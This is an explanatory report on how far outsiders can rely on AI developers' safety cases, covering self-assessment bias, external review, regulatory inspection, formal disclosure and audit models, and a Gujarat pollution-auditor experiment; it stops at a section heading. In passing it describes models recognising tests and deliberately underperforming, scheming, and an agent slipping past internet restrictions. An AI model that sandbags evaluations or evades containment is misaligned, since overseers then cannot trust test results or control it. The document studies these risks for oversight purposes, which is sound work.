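# When outsiders can rely on an AI developer's own safety case: self-assessment, external review and regulatory inspection

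## What a safety case is, who writes it and who checks it

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that builds the system normally writes it before a decision such as whether to start up a reactor, run a railway or release an AI model. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board, customer or regulator then uses it to decide. The United Kingdom formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. In the past few years, developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to write similar documents. Governments, insurers and firms that build products on these models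 have to decide how far to rely on a document whose author benefits if it concludes that the system is safe enough.

Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to work mainly with design rules, and a plant or vehicle that followed them counted as safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a developer could follow the rules without ever assessing the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Showing that the design meets a standard or that the company ran the best available tests is not enough.

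### The parts of a safety case

At the head of the document stands the top-level claim, the single statement that the whole safety case has to establish. Below it come sub-claims, which together should imply it, and below those the evidence: test results, expert judgements, mathematical models, records of how the company works. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. The scope fixes the conditions under which all of this holds. A small invented example, for a developer that wants to release a chatbot called M, looks like this:

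| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | M, offered through an online account, cannot give an amateur serious help in breaking into a company's network. |
| Sub-claims | (1) Serious help would require M either to find unknown software flaws or to combine known flaws into a working attack. (2) M cannot find unknown flaws. (3) M cannot combine known ones. |
| Evidence | M failed test A, a set of flaw-finding tasks, and test B, a set of simulated networks. |
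| Defeaters | The testers were under pressure to release and picked unsuitable tasks. M recognised the tests and performed below its ability. |
| Scope | This version of M, with its present tools, for one year. |

Sub-claim (1) is easy to overlook, but the example's argument fails without it, because two failed tests prove nothing about network break-ins until someone explains why those two abilities are the ones that matter. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in a published template for AI safety cases, where no argument linked the evidence to the claim that the system posed no risk of novel cyberattack.

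The first defeater in the table is based on one in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which is that evaluators may bias tasks under pressure. The second reflects a warning by Buhl and colleagues that models may strategically adjust their behaviour to pass an evaluation. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a safety case's author can respond to a defeater by adding new claims, supplying new evidence or judging that the doubt does not apply. For instance, the developer could answer the doubt about the testers by having outside experts choose the tasks and attaching their report.

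Buhl and colleagues also sketch a fuller version. They define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths. They then argue from inability, claiming that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it stays below a set of capability "red lines". The sketch leaves a margin for abilities that the model gains after release through better prompting, supporting software or further training. If those gains exceed the margin, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness. A model's failure on capability tests cannot by itself show that the risk is below one in ten million, so the case depends mostly on the judgment of the experts who chose the red lines.

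Inability is one of four types of argument that Buhl and colleagues take from earlier work by Clymer and colleagues. A developer can also argue from control (safeguards would stop the model from doing harm), trustworthiness (the model reliably does no harm although it could) or deference (other AI systems have vouched for it). In 2024 only inability arguments had reasonably established methods, and Buhl and colleagues expected these arguments to stop working as models grew more capable. By November 2026 OpenAI was relying on control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company could not yet fully rely on alignment, the model's own tendency to act as intended, so during research it depended heavily on security and on sandboxes (closed-off computing environments).

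### Why the developer writes it, and the trouble with that

One reason for developers to write safety cases is that expertise in frontier AI sits largely inside a few companies, which learn about a new model earlier and in more detail than anyone else. Buhl and colleagues add that some of what these companies' engineers know is hard to pass on, even where the law requires them to share it. Another reason is that a safety case makes the company that creates the risk responsible for working out which safety practices are adequate. Under fixed rules, that task falls to a regulator with less information and money than the companies it oversees.

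The developer writes the safety case and also has the strongest reason to find the system safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the author sets out to show that the system is safe rather than to judge impartially whether it is. The best-known result is confirmation bias, in which people look for information that fits what they already believe and read ambiguous information in its favour. The paper also lists overconfidence, groupthink and deference to authority as likely influences. It bases these expectations on general psychological research, not on measurements taken at AI companies.

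Incentives add to the bias. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches at OpenAI, left the company in 2026 and criticised its "perpetual sprints" in *The Atlantic*, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. This is one former employee's account, and the press reports of it do not identify a safety report that was wrong because of rushed work. But Robinson was close to the writing of those reports, and the first defeater in the example covers the kind of pressure he describes.

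Developers also control what outsiders see. OpenAI published a record of its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and proposed to use it in setting capability limits for the whole industry. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that the numbers come from the company's internal code and that third parties cannot verify them.

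### Which AI documents now play this role

Google DeepMind has written a case that its models lack the abilities needed for scheming, which means covertly working against their developers' intentions. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which periodically assess the catastrophic risk from its models and are close to safety cases in form. Feakins and colleagues note that both companies also refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies on dangerous capabilities and the precautions those capabilities require. A safety case covers one system and must explain why following the policy makes that system safe enough, as well as confirm that the developer followed it.

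OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". OpenAI conceded that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because each new level of capability brings emergent complexity. The company had just paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

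OpenAI's guidelines call for an argument about three technical layers: how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the model's actions. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and the developer should publish the findings of its investigations into serious incidents. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the developer should also store agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them afterwards, and set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before the run is blocked. According to the same report, OpenAI cautions that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

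In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi judged that full implementation would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice but still fall short of a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his reservations is that listing known risks encourages readers to treat the list as complete. In its November post, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and again before public release. Within two months, what had been an aspiration for one stage of training was described as a practice across three stages. This is OpenAI's own description, so outsiders have the same reasons to check it as any other self-assessment.

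### Three layers of checking

**Internal review** is a check by employees of the developer who did not write the safety case. These reviewers can see everything the company has and can intervene while the system is still being developed. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, 卜 reports, someone who did not write the case writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. OpenAI already had an internal Safety Advisory Group, which, according to OpenAI's *updating our preparedness framework*, reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and advises the leadership on release. The November post is worded more loosely. The group "may" review the company's determinations, and a safety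 committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

All these people answer to the organisation whose work they judge, and many of them share the authors' assumptions. thezvi would extend the veto to board members and technical staff so that it does not sit at a single level of management, but it would still stay inside the company.

**External review** is a check by an organisation outside the developer that has no legal power over it. An outside reviewer can bring different assumptions, rerun selected tests and disagree publicly, within whatever limits it has agreed with the developer. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four such assessors for work that it described as complementing its safety cases, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An external reviewer sees only what the developer agrees to show, and cannot stop a release. Reviewers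 also usually arrive after the developer has spent its money and fixed its design. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter way of building safety cases, counts competent outside reviewers among the good defences against confirmation bias, but observes that they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end.

The value of an outside review also depends on the reviewer's independence from the developer's money, control and assumptions. A reviewer can be independent in one of these ways but not the others. For example, a university group with public funding may still run the developer's own tests and accept the developer's view of which dangers matter.

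**Regulatory inspection** is a check by a public authority that can demand information, enter premises, run tests and impose consequences. Only such an authority can force a developer to hand over documents or forbid it to operate. In the nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries, a regulator must approve a safety case before granting a licence, and nuclear regulators often comment on early drafts. Buhl and colleagues also describe weaker arrangements, in which the authority receives safety cases to learn from them, or consults them after an accident to decide whether the developer was negligent.

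A regulator with legal powers may still lack technical knowledge. Assessing a safety case takes judgement, so an inadequate one may pass, and an authority that no longer writes its own rules may come to depend on the industry for expertise. Buhl and colleagues do not count either danger as a clear disadvantage compared with fixed rules, because rules can contain loopholes and industry can lobby the people who write them. Regulators' powers over frontier AI are still disputed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold, but InfoCom notes that their text does not specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

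### What a reader must settle before relying on a safety case

Relying on a safety case means acting on its conclusion without redoing the work behind it. A hospital that installs M because its developer has shown it to be safe relies on the case, and so does a ministry that decides not to intervene for the same reason. A reader has four questions to answer before relying on a case.

1. Did the developer report the evidence truthfully? In the example, M may have passed part of test A, or the testers may have stopped the runs early. A careful reading of the document will not reveal this. Somebody has to look at the original records or repeat the test, and Buhl and colleagues recommend that reviewers do so for selected items, since repeating everything would defeat the purpose. Transcripts that nobody can alter make such a check worth more.

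2. Is the evidence complete? Every figure can be accurate while the developer leaves out test C, which M passed, or never runs it. *Assurance 2.0* asks authors to search for defeaters systematically and to document the search as part of the case. A reader can then at least see where the authors looked. To learn where they did not look, the reader needs access to people and files beyond the case itself.

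3. Does the argument follow? Suppose the evidence is true and complete, and M really did fail both tests. If an amateur could also break in with the help of persuasive fake emails, and M writes those well, sub-claim (1) is false and the conclusion falls with it. An expert can often find such a fault from the text alone, without any cooperation from the developer.

4. Does the case still hold today? M may have received new tools since the tests, or users may have found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past its safeguards. Buhl and colleagues advise developers to track whether safeguards perform after release as the case assumed, and to name in advance the events that would require an update. OpenAI's guidelines include a plan to pause all affected training runs when a new finding, such as a security flaw, may invalidate the case.

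A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Outside experts may find the logic sound in a safety case whose test results are wrong, and an inspector may confirm every result in a case that describes an earlier model.

### The dispute over safety cases

Supporters value safety cases because they are comprehensive and flexible. A developer can combine test results, forecasts and expert opinion in one assessment and choose methods that suit the system, whereas fixed rules soon go out of date when the technology changes this fast. Critics cited by Buhl and colleagues, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that safety cases create a false sense of assurance and that an adequate case is very hard to write and review. Confirmation bias strengthens this criticism. An author who already believes the system is safe can fill a long, orderly document with support for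 that belief, and the flexibility that supporters value lets the author pick the methods that support it best.

Experience in other industries does not settle whether safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they do, and that such evidence is hard to produce because the accidents in question are rare. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but many of them write safety cases for a living, so their approval is weak evidence on the point the critics raise.

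Feakins and colleagues defend safety cases but criticise how AI researchers have used them. They argue that AI developers rely on the reputation safety cases earned in older industries while leaving out much of the practice that earned it. Engineers in those industries begin the case with the first design decisions and maintain it until the system is retired. AI developers mostly argue, at release, that they have looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft engines are safe because of choices made throughout their design, and that test flights without a crash would not be enough. A case written only to confirm that a finished product is safe risks becoming "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company had already decided. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects"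 and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is meant for gathering evidence about risk throughout development.

The two camps also differ over how to keep authors honest. *Assurance 2.0* recommends a counter-case, a full argument that the top-level claim is false. Some AI researchers have suggested a similar "risk case" that a reviewer would read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that its inventors meant the risk case to replace safety cases, and that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence examined the idea and rejected it. A counter-case by the developer's own staff would still draw on evidence that the developer had chosen to collect.

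## Formal models of when a second check adds confidence

Economists have long studied what an outsider can conclude from evidence that an interested party has selected. Engineers have separately worked out how much confidence a second line of argument adds to a safety claim. Their models come from product markets, company audits, law enforcement and nuclear engineering, so the numbers do not carry over to AI developers. The models are more useful for identifying the conditions under which a check gives a reader more confidence.

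### What a reader can infer from silence

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that sellers who may not lie cannot pass off poor goods as average by staying silent, if buyers are rational. Suppose a closed box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows the number. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could truthfully have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers conclude that a box without a label is empty.

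In the general argument, a seller can always disclose the exact quality and receive the price that buyers pay for it. Suppose sellers of qualities 3, 6 and 7 all make the same vague statement. Buyers pay one price for that statement, and it will be lower than the price of a known quality 7 because the quality might be 3 or 6. So the quality-7 seller discloses, the quality-6 seller then has the same reason to disclose, and any seller who is still vague must have quality 3. Economists call this unravelling. Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year in *Good News and Bad News*, about a salesman who chooses which facts to show a buyer. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman leaves out is unfavourable.

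Several of the assumptions behind unravelling fail for AI. If they held, governments would not have to force anyone to publish a safety case. They could treat every missing test result as a bad one, and developers with good results would hurry to publish.

The result covers only statements that anyone can easily check afterwards, such as a diamond's weight. It does not cover a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, because nobody can settle what "best" means. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* similarly distinguishes hard information, such as the results of an experiment, from soft information, such as a subjective assessment. In the case for the chatbot M, the failure on test A is hard information if an outsider can rerun the test, while the judgement that tests A and B cover the abilities that matter is soft. Even a number is of little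 use to outsiders if it comes from internal code they cannot run, as with OpenAI's perplexity record.

Explaining also has to take little time and effort. Grossman points out that a doctor could not describe his contribution to the study of ulcers without first giving the patient years of medical training. AI engineers have the same trouble explaining what they know from experience.

Apple sellers can count their apples, but an AI developer may never have run the test that would expose a problem. Suppose M's safety case has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, test C would reveal it, and the case doesn't mention test C. If the reader knows that the developer ran the test and would have reported a good result, the omission makes the flaw certain. If the reader thinks there is only a 50% chance that the developer ran it, the omission raises the probability of a flaw to just 33%. Among 100 such developers,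 50 did not run the test, and 10 of those have a flawed case. Of the 50 that ran it, 40 found no flaw and reported the result, while 10 found a flaw and left the test out. So 20 of the 60 developers that don't mention the test have a flawed case.

A developer can therefore gain by not running a test, or by hiding that it ran one. If developers had to list every test they had run, even without the results, outsiders could again draw much of the inference, though someone would have to check the list against the company's records.

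Finally, buyers in these models pay less when a seller withholds information. But much of the harm from an AI model may fall on people who are not its customers, such as the owner of a network that an amateur breaks into with M's help. Customers who bear little of the risk have little reason to pay less for a product with a thin safety case.

When nobody can verify quality, Grossman suggests a warranty on something buyers can observe. Few people can judge how well a car is built, but everyone can see when it breaks down. If badly built cars break down more often, a seller who offers less than a full warranty reveals the quality of its cars. An AI developer could similarly accept full liability for harm. This might work for ordinary failures, where the company can pay, but it works badly for catastrophes. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, and promising compensation for a rare disaster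 could cost a careless developer little more than a careful one.

### Claims that nobody can verify

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models the opposite extreme, in which an informed sender gives advice that costs nothing to send and that the receiver cannot check. Economists call such advice cheap talk. How much the receiver learns depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge.

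In an example of the standard version, a system's safety is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the developer always wants the reader to act as if it were 0.1 higher than it is. The reader would disregard an exact figure, expecting the developer to inflate it. The most informative stable arrangement has only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The reader acts on the midpoint of the range reported, either 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose system is at exactly 0.3 wants the reader to act on 0.4, halfway between those midpoints, so it gains nothing by switching messages. If the developer wants the reader to overestimate safety by 0.25 or more, no message is informative.

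A statement like "we judge the remaining risk to be very low" is cheap talk unless the developer attaches something a reader can check. It may still help readers separate a terrible system from the rest, but they should not rely on it to distinguish "low" risk from "very low" risk. An outside reviewer can help by making some of the developer's claims verifiable or by giving an opinion that isn't shaped by the developer's wish to exaggerate.

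### How much a second reviewer removes

To see what an outside reviewer adds, suppose that 20% of 1,000 safety cases, or 200, have a serious flaw. Internal review catches 60% of the flawed cases and raises no false alarms, so it stops 120 cases and passes 880, of which 80 are flawed. A reader who knows only that a case passed internal review should put the chance of a serious flaw at 80 in 880, or 9.1%.

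An external reviewer now looks at the 880 cases, also without false alarms.

| External reviewer | Flawed cases stopped | Flawed cases among those that pass | Remaining chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 of 880 | 9.1% |
| Catches half of the remaining flaws and reports them all | 40 | 40 of 840 | 4.8% |
| Shares the insiders' evidence and assumptions, and catches a tenth | 8 | 72 of 872 | 8.3% |
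| Catches half but reports only half of those | 20 | 60 of 860 | 7.0% |

The chance that a safety case is flawed after passing every review is fm / (fm + 1 − f), where f is the starting chance of a flaw and m is the share of flaws that all the reviews miss. External review lowers m only by catching flaws that the insiders missed, so a reviewer's overall success rate is a poor measure of what the reviewer adds. If the reviewer who shares the insiders' assumptions would catch 120 of the 200 flaws alone, as internal review does, but 112 of them are flaws the insiders also catch, the reviewer adds only 8. The risk would then be 8.3%, whereas a reader who knew only that each review catches 60% of flaws might treat the two as independent and expect 3.8%.

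With these numbers, a reviewer who brings a fresh view but suppresses half of the findings is worth more to the reader than a completely honest one who looks where the insiders have already looked. Other numbers would reverse the order. Honesty and a fresh view are separate qualities, so a reader who asks only about conflicts of interest won't find out whether the reviewer looked anywhere new.

The 9.1% figure also depends on the developer stopping every case in which its own staff find a flaw. If it conceals half of those findings and releases the systems anyway, 940 cases pass, 140 of them flawed, and the risk is 14.9%.

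### Two arguments that share an assumption

Engineers ran into the problem of overlap when they tried to justify very low failure rates for software in nuclear plants. One argument was seldom enough, so they supported the same claim with two, which they call the legs of a multi-legged argument. The safety case for the reactor protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had two such legs.

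*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) examines how much confidence the second leg adds. It divides each leg into a claim, evidence and assumptions. For example, the claim might be that protection software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If the software handles 4,603 test demands without failing, a reader can be 99% confident in the claim, provided that the tests resemble real operation. A reader who is only 99% sure that they do has about twice as much doubt about the claim, roughly 2%. Further tests of the same kind reduce the doubt that comes from limited evidence, but not the doubt about the assumption.

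Let α be the doubt that remains when the assumptions are true, and p the chance that they are false. The reader's doubt about the claim is then at most α(1 − p) + p. With both at 10%, the doubt is 19% and the confidence 81%. Now add a second leg of the same strength, and let r be the chance that the assumptions of both legs are false. The doubt becomes at most α(1 − r) + r, which gives these results:

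| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 1%, as if the assumptions were independent | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10%, when they always fail together | 81%, the same as with one leg |

The formula is conservative because it gives two sound legs no more weight than one. If the reader instead treats a claim as certain when both legs are sound, the figure for independent assumptions rises to 97.2%.

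Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions are often independent. An engineer who learns that the tests did not represent real use has reason to think that the team misunderstood the system in other ways too. Bloomfield and Littlewood also cite a study of physicists, who for more than a century were overconfident about their measurements of constants such as the speed of light, even though many rival laboratories repeated one another's work.

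In one kind of second leg on their list, which is directly relevant to AI, two teams of experts work from the same evidence without talking to each other. An external reviewer who receives only the finished safety case is like the second team. They may catch an error in the insiders' reasoning. But if M recognised the tests and hid its ability, both teams will be wrong, however little they communicate.

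A second argument of a different kind can add more confidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood combine a statistical leg, which alone gives 81% confidence, with a mathematical proof that the program matches its specification, which alone gives 90%. If the assumptions are independent, the pair gives 98.1%. Part of the improvement comes from the proof, which leaves no doubt if its assumptions hold. AI developers have nothing comparable for a large model, but they could still ask the outside reviewer for a different type of evidence, such as an examination of M's internal workings instead of another set of tasks. If the legs are chosen so that their assumptions rarely fail together, each leg can assume less and therefore needs more evidence.

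Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argue in *Confidence* that a proper assessment of risk needs a number for the confidence in a claim. But Bloomfield and Littlewood say that assigning values to the many terms in such formulas is hugely difficult. The term r is especially hard to estimate because it concerns mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

### Good news that lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a fuller model as a Bayesian network, which connects uncertain quantities through conditional probabilities. One leg again tests the software, and the other proves that it matches its specification. The tests depend on an oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. The proof depends on a correct specification. Someone who misunderstood the system's purpose could get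 both the oracle and the specification wrong.

With one set of beliefs, each leg of the argument alone left a doubt of 12% and the two together left 4.5%, so the second leg removed almost two-thirds of the doubt. The result depended heavily on how often the assumptions behind both legs were wrong together. In another example, the evidence was 4,602 tests without a failure and a successful proof, and the specification had a 20% chance of being wrong. With the same evidence, the remaining doubt was 0.022% if the oracle was right whenever the specification was wrong, but 9.8%, more than 400 times as much, if the oracle was wrong in all of those cases.

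More surprisingly, a second favourable result can leave the reader less confident than the first one did. Littlewood and Wright give an example in which an expert judges the claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None yet | 80.01% |
| Successful proof only | 96.59% |
| 10,006 tests without failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

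Either result alone raises confidence, but adding the proof to the tests lowers it. The expert believes that hardly any software is perfect, so a proof against a correct specification should succeed only about once in a hundred attempts. Under the model's conservative assumption, a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds. A successful proof therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong, from 0.04% after the tests alone to 3.7%. In this example, a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, and clean tests are not evidence of correctness if the oracle is wrong.

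Testing alone can have the same effect. In another example, the expert's confidence fell from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure, because the expert began to suspect that the test oracle was missing failures.

Littlewood and Wright do not claim that real experts reason from such beliefs. They note that some of the values look unrealistic, including the expert's initial near-certainty that the specification is correct, and that their cautious assumptions may produce part of the effect. They looked for a case in which tests lowered confidence after a successful proof and found none. But people reason in a similar way in ordinary life, as when a perfect score makes a teacher doubt the exam.

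The same suspicion can arise about M's safety case. If M fails all of several thousand flaw-finding tasks, including easy ones, a careful reader will wonder whether the test software works or whether M is holding back. A second reviewer who runs the same software and gets the same result does not remove that worry. Running the software on another model that is known to find such flaws would show whether it can record a success. The reviewer would need a different kind of evidence to find out whether M is holding back.

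### Reviewers who stay quiet

The reviewer in the last row of the example finds flaws but does not report them all. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) analyses this danger for shareholders who depend on audits because the manager knows more than they do. In the model, the internal auditor is free but may collude with the manager, while the external auditor costs money and never colludes. The best contract may then be to use external audits at random. This saves the shareholders from paying for one every time, while a manager considering bribing the internal auditor still faces the risk of an external audit.

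A heavier penalty for the manager also increases the bribe the manager is willing to offer. A developer that would lose 100 if a flaw came out would pay a reviewer up to 100 for silence. If the penalty doubles, the developer would pay up to 200, and whoever wants the reviewer to stay honest has to offer more than that. Kofman and Lawarree conclude that maximum deterrence is not desirable, even when auditing is free and the law sets no upper limit on punishment. They also find that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager's liability is high. In this model, even an honest reviewer adds nothing if it has little access to the developer and the developer faces no consequences.

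The bribe to someone reviewing an AI developer could be next year's contract or early access to a new AI model rather than cash, and nobody would have to mention it. The external auditor in the formal model is incorruptible by assumption. The field experiments on auditors are evidence on whether paid auditors behave that way.

*On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) models two kinds of auditor, honest and dishonest, whom the employer cannot tell apart. The employer must either reward every auditor for refusing bribes, including those who would have refused anyway, or tolerate collusion and accept weaker deterrence. In the running example, the 7.0% risk would fit a pool in which half the reviewers suppress whatever they find. Paying all of them enough to stay honest would lower the risk to 4.8%, but half of that money would go to reviewers who were already reporting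 everything. Whether the reduction of 2.2 percentage points is worth the money depends on how bad the flaws are.

### How often an inspector has to look

Unlike a hired reviewer, a regulator can punish concealment. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out when the threat of punishment makes people report their own offences. In their model, an authority examines people with probability p and imposes a penalty s on anyone it finds to have done harm. People who confess beforehand pay a smaller amount r and avoid examination. If examinations detect every offence, an offender confesses when r is at most the expected penalty, p × s. If examinations detect only a fraction d of offences, the expected penalty falls to p × d × s, and r must be no higher than that for the offender to confess.

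For an AI developer, admitting a serious flaw costs more than a fine. It may delay the release, drive customers away and require months of extra work. Let G stand for everything that the developer gains by concealing the flaw, and F for the penalty if an inspector discovers the concealment. Honest reporting pays when

p × d × F ≥ G, or equivalently p ≥ G / (d × F).

With a gain of 10, a penalty of 100 and a detection rate of 0.5, the regulator must inspect at least 10 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.2 of safety cases, or one in five, and developers must not know in advance which ones.

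If inspectors detect only one concealed flaw in ten, they have to inspect every case. If the gain is 60 and the probability of detection stays at 0.5, no rate of inspection is enough, because the expected penalty cannot exceed 50. Kaplow and Shavell cap the penalty at the offender's wealth. If inspectors miss half of the concealed flaws, a developer that stands to gain more than half its wealth from one release would therefore conceal a flaw even if inspection were certain. How close real regulators come to meeting the condition depends on the penalties and inspections that current AI laws allow.

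A regulator can also encourage honesty by reducing what a developer loses when it admits a flaw. If the developer may repair the flaw and release the model a month later, at a loss of 4, an inspection probability of 0.08 is enough. But a smaller loss also weakens the developer's reason to avoid the flaw in the first place. Kaplow and Shavell handle this by setting the payment for confessing equal to the expected penalty for hiding. An offender then expects to pay the same either way, and the authority saves the expense of examining everyone who confesses.

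In their model, when people can commit several kinds of harm, the best policy most often examines those who report no harm and never examines those who confess to the worst acts, since they have nothing worse to hide. By this logic, an inspector with limited time should start with the safety cases that report no problems. If the incentives work, every guilty party confesses, so anyone the authority punishes for false reporting is innocent and was punished because an inspector made a mistake.

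The same calculation applies to the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer would gain 10 in further business by suppressing a finding and lose 40 if exposed. Suppose also that a back-check, a second measurement taken at random to test the first reviewer's honesty, detects a suppressed finding half the time. To deter suppression, the probability of a back-check must be at least 10 / (0.5 × 40) = 0.5. A reviewer with little to lose needs more frequent checks than one with a valuable reputation.

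In the running example, a developer that conceals half of its internal findings leaves readers with a risk of 14.9%. Inspection that meets the condition brings the risk back to 9.1%. This kind of inspection cannot lower it further, because the developer's staff never found the other 80 flaws and so cannot report them.

### Errors that incentives do not reach

Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that some people fail to report because they do not know what they have done, such as a firm that does not realise a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Others underestimate the penalty or the chance of facing it. An AI developer that misreads its own test results is like the firm, and a higher penalty for concealment will not make it report a flaw it has not recognised. A penalty that applies only to known flaws may even encourage a developer to test less, for the same reason that silence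 about test C is safer if nobody can prove that the test took place.

None of these models covers dangers that nobody has thought of. Grossman's buyers know that the box holds apples, and at most 100 of them. The reviewers in the running example catch a fixed share of the flaws, which assumes that every flaw can be found. Suppose instead that 2% of safety cases contain a danger that neither the developer nor any reviewer knows to look for. Then no amount of reviewing for familiar dangers brings the risk below 2%, but several clean reviews in a row may persuade the reader that it is lower.

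The models also treat the reviewer's competence as known. The example assumes that a good external reviewer catches half of the remaining flaws, but a reader who is choosing a reviewer has no such figure. Suppose a reviewer is equally likely to be able (catching half of the flaws) or useless (catching none). A pass from this reviewer leaves a risk of 7.0%, the same as a pass from an able reviewer who reports only half of their findings. After fifty passes in a row, the chance that this reviewer is able falls from 50% to about 9%, because an able reviewer would find a flaw in about one in every 22 cases that had passed internal review. A developer that chooses reviewers by how smoothly past reviews went will tend to choose those who find nothing.

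A reader can measure a reviewer's competence directly by planting known flaws in a practice safety case and counting how many the reviewer finds. If the developer's own staff review the same case, comparing the two lists also shows how many flaws only the outsider caught, which is the number the reader needs. Planted flaws have to be of kinds that somebody already knows about, so a good score is no evidence that the reviewer can find other kinds.

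## Field experiments and audit records: who pays the reviewer and who checks the reviewer

The formal models take a reviewer's honesty as given. To measure it, someone has to repeat the reviewer's work on the same object at nearly the same time and compare the results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) did this for industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. It compared auditors whom the polluting plants had chosen and paid with auditors who worked under different terms.

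### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires an audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure pollutants in the air and wastewater. The firm sends its report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Prices were also so low that some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Plants paid about $480 per audit on average, and some people in the trade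 said that a plant could buy a report for $200 to $300, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the sample, cost about $800.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old rules. The reform had four parts:

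1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, which covered the cost of a proper audit and left a small margin.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. In these back-checks they measured the same pollutants at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The colleges never audited plants of this class themselves.
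4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors beforehand. The researchers could then compare the auditors' readings with the colleges' readings of the same pollutants in both groups.

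### What the auditors reported and what the plants emitted

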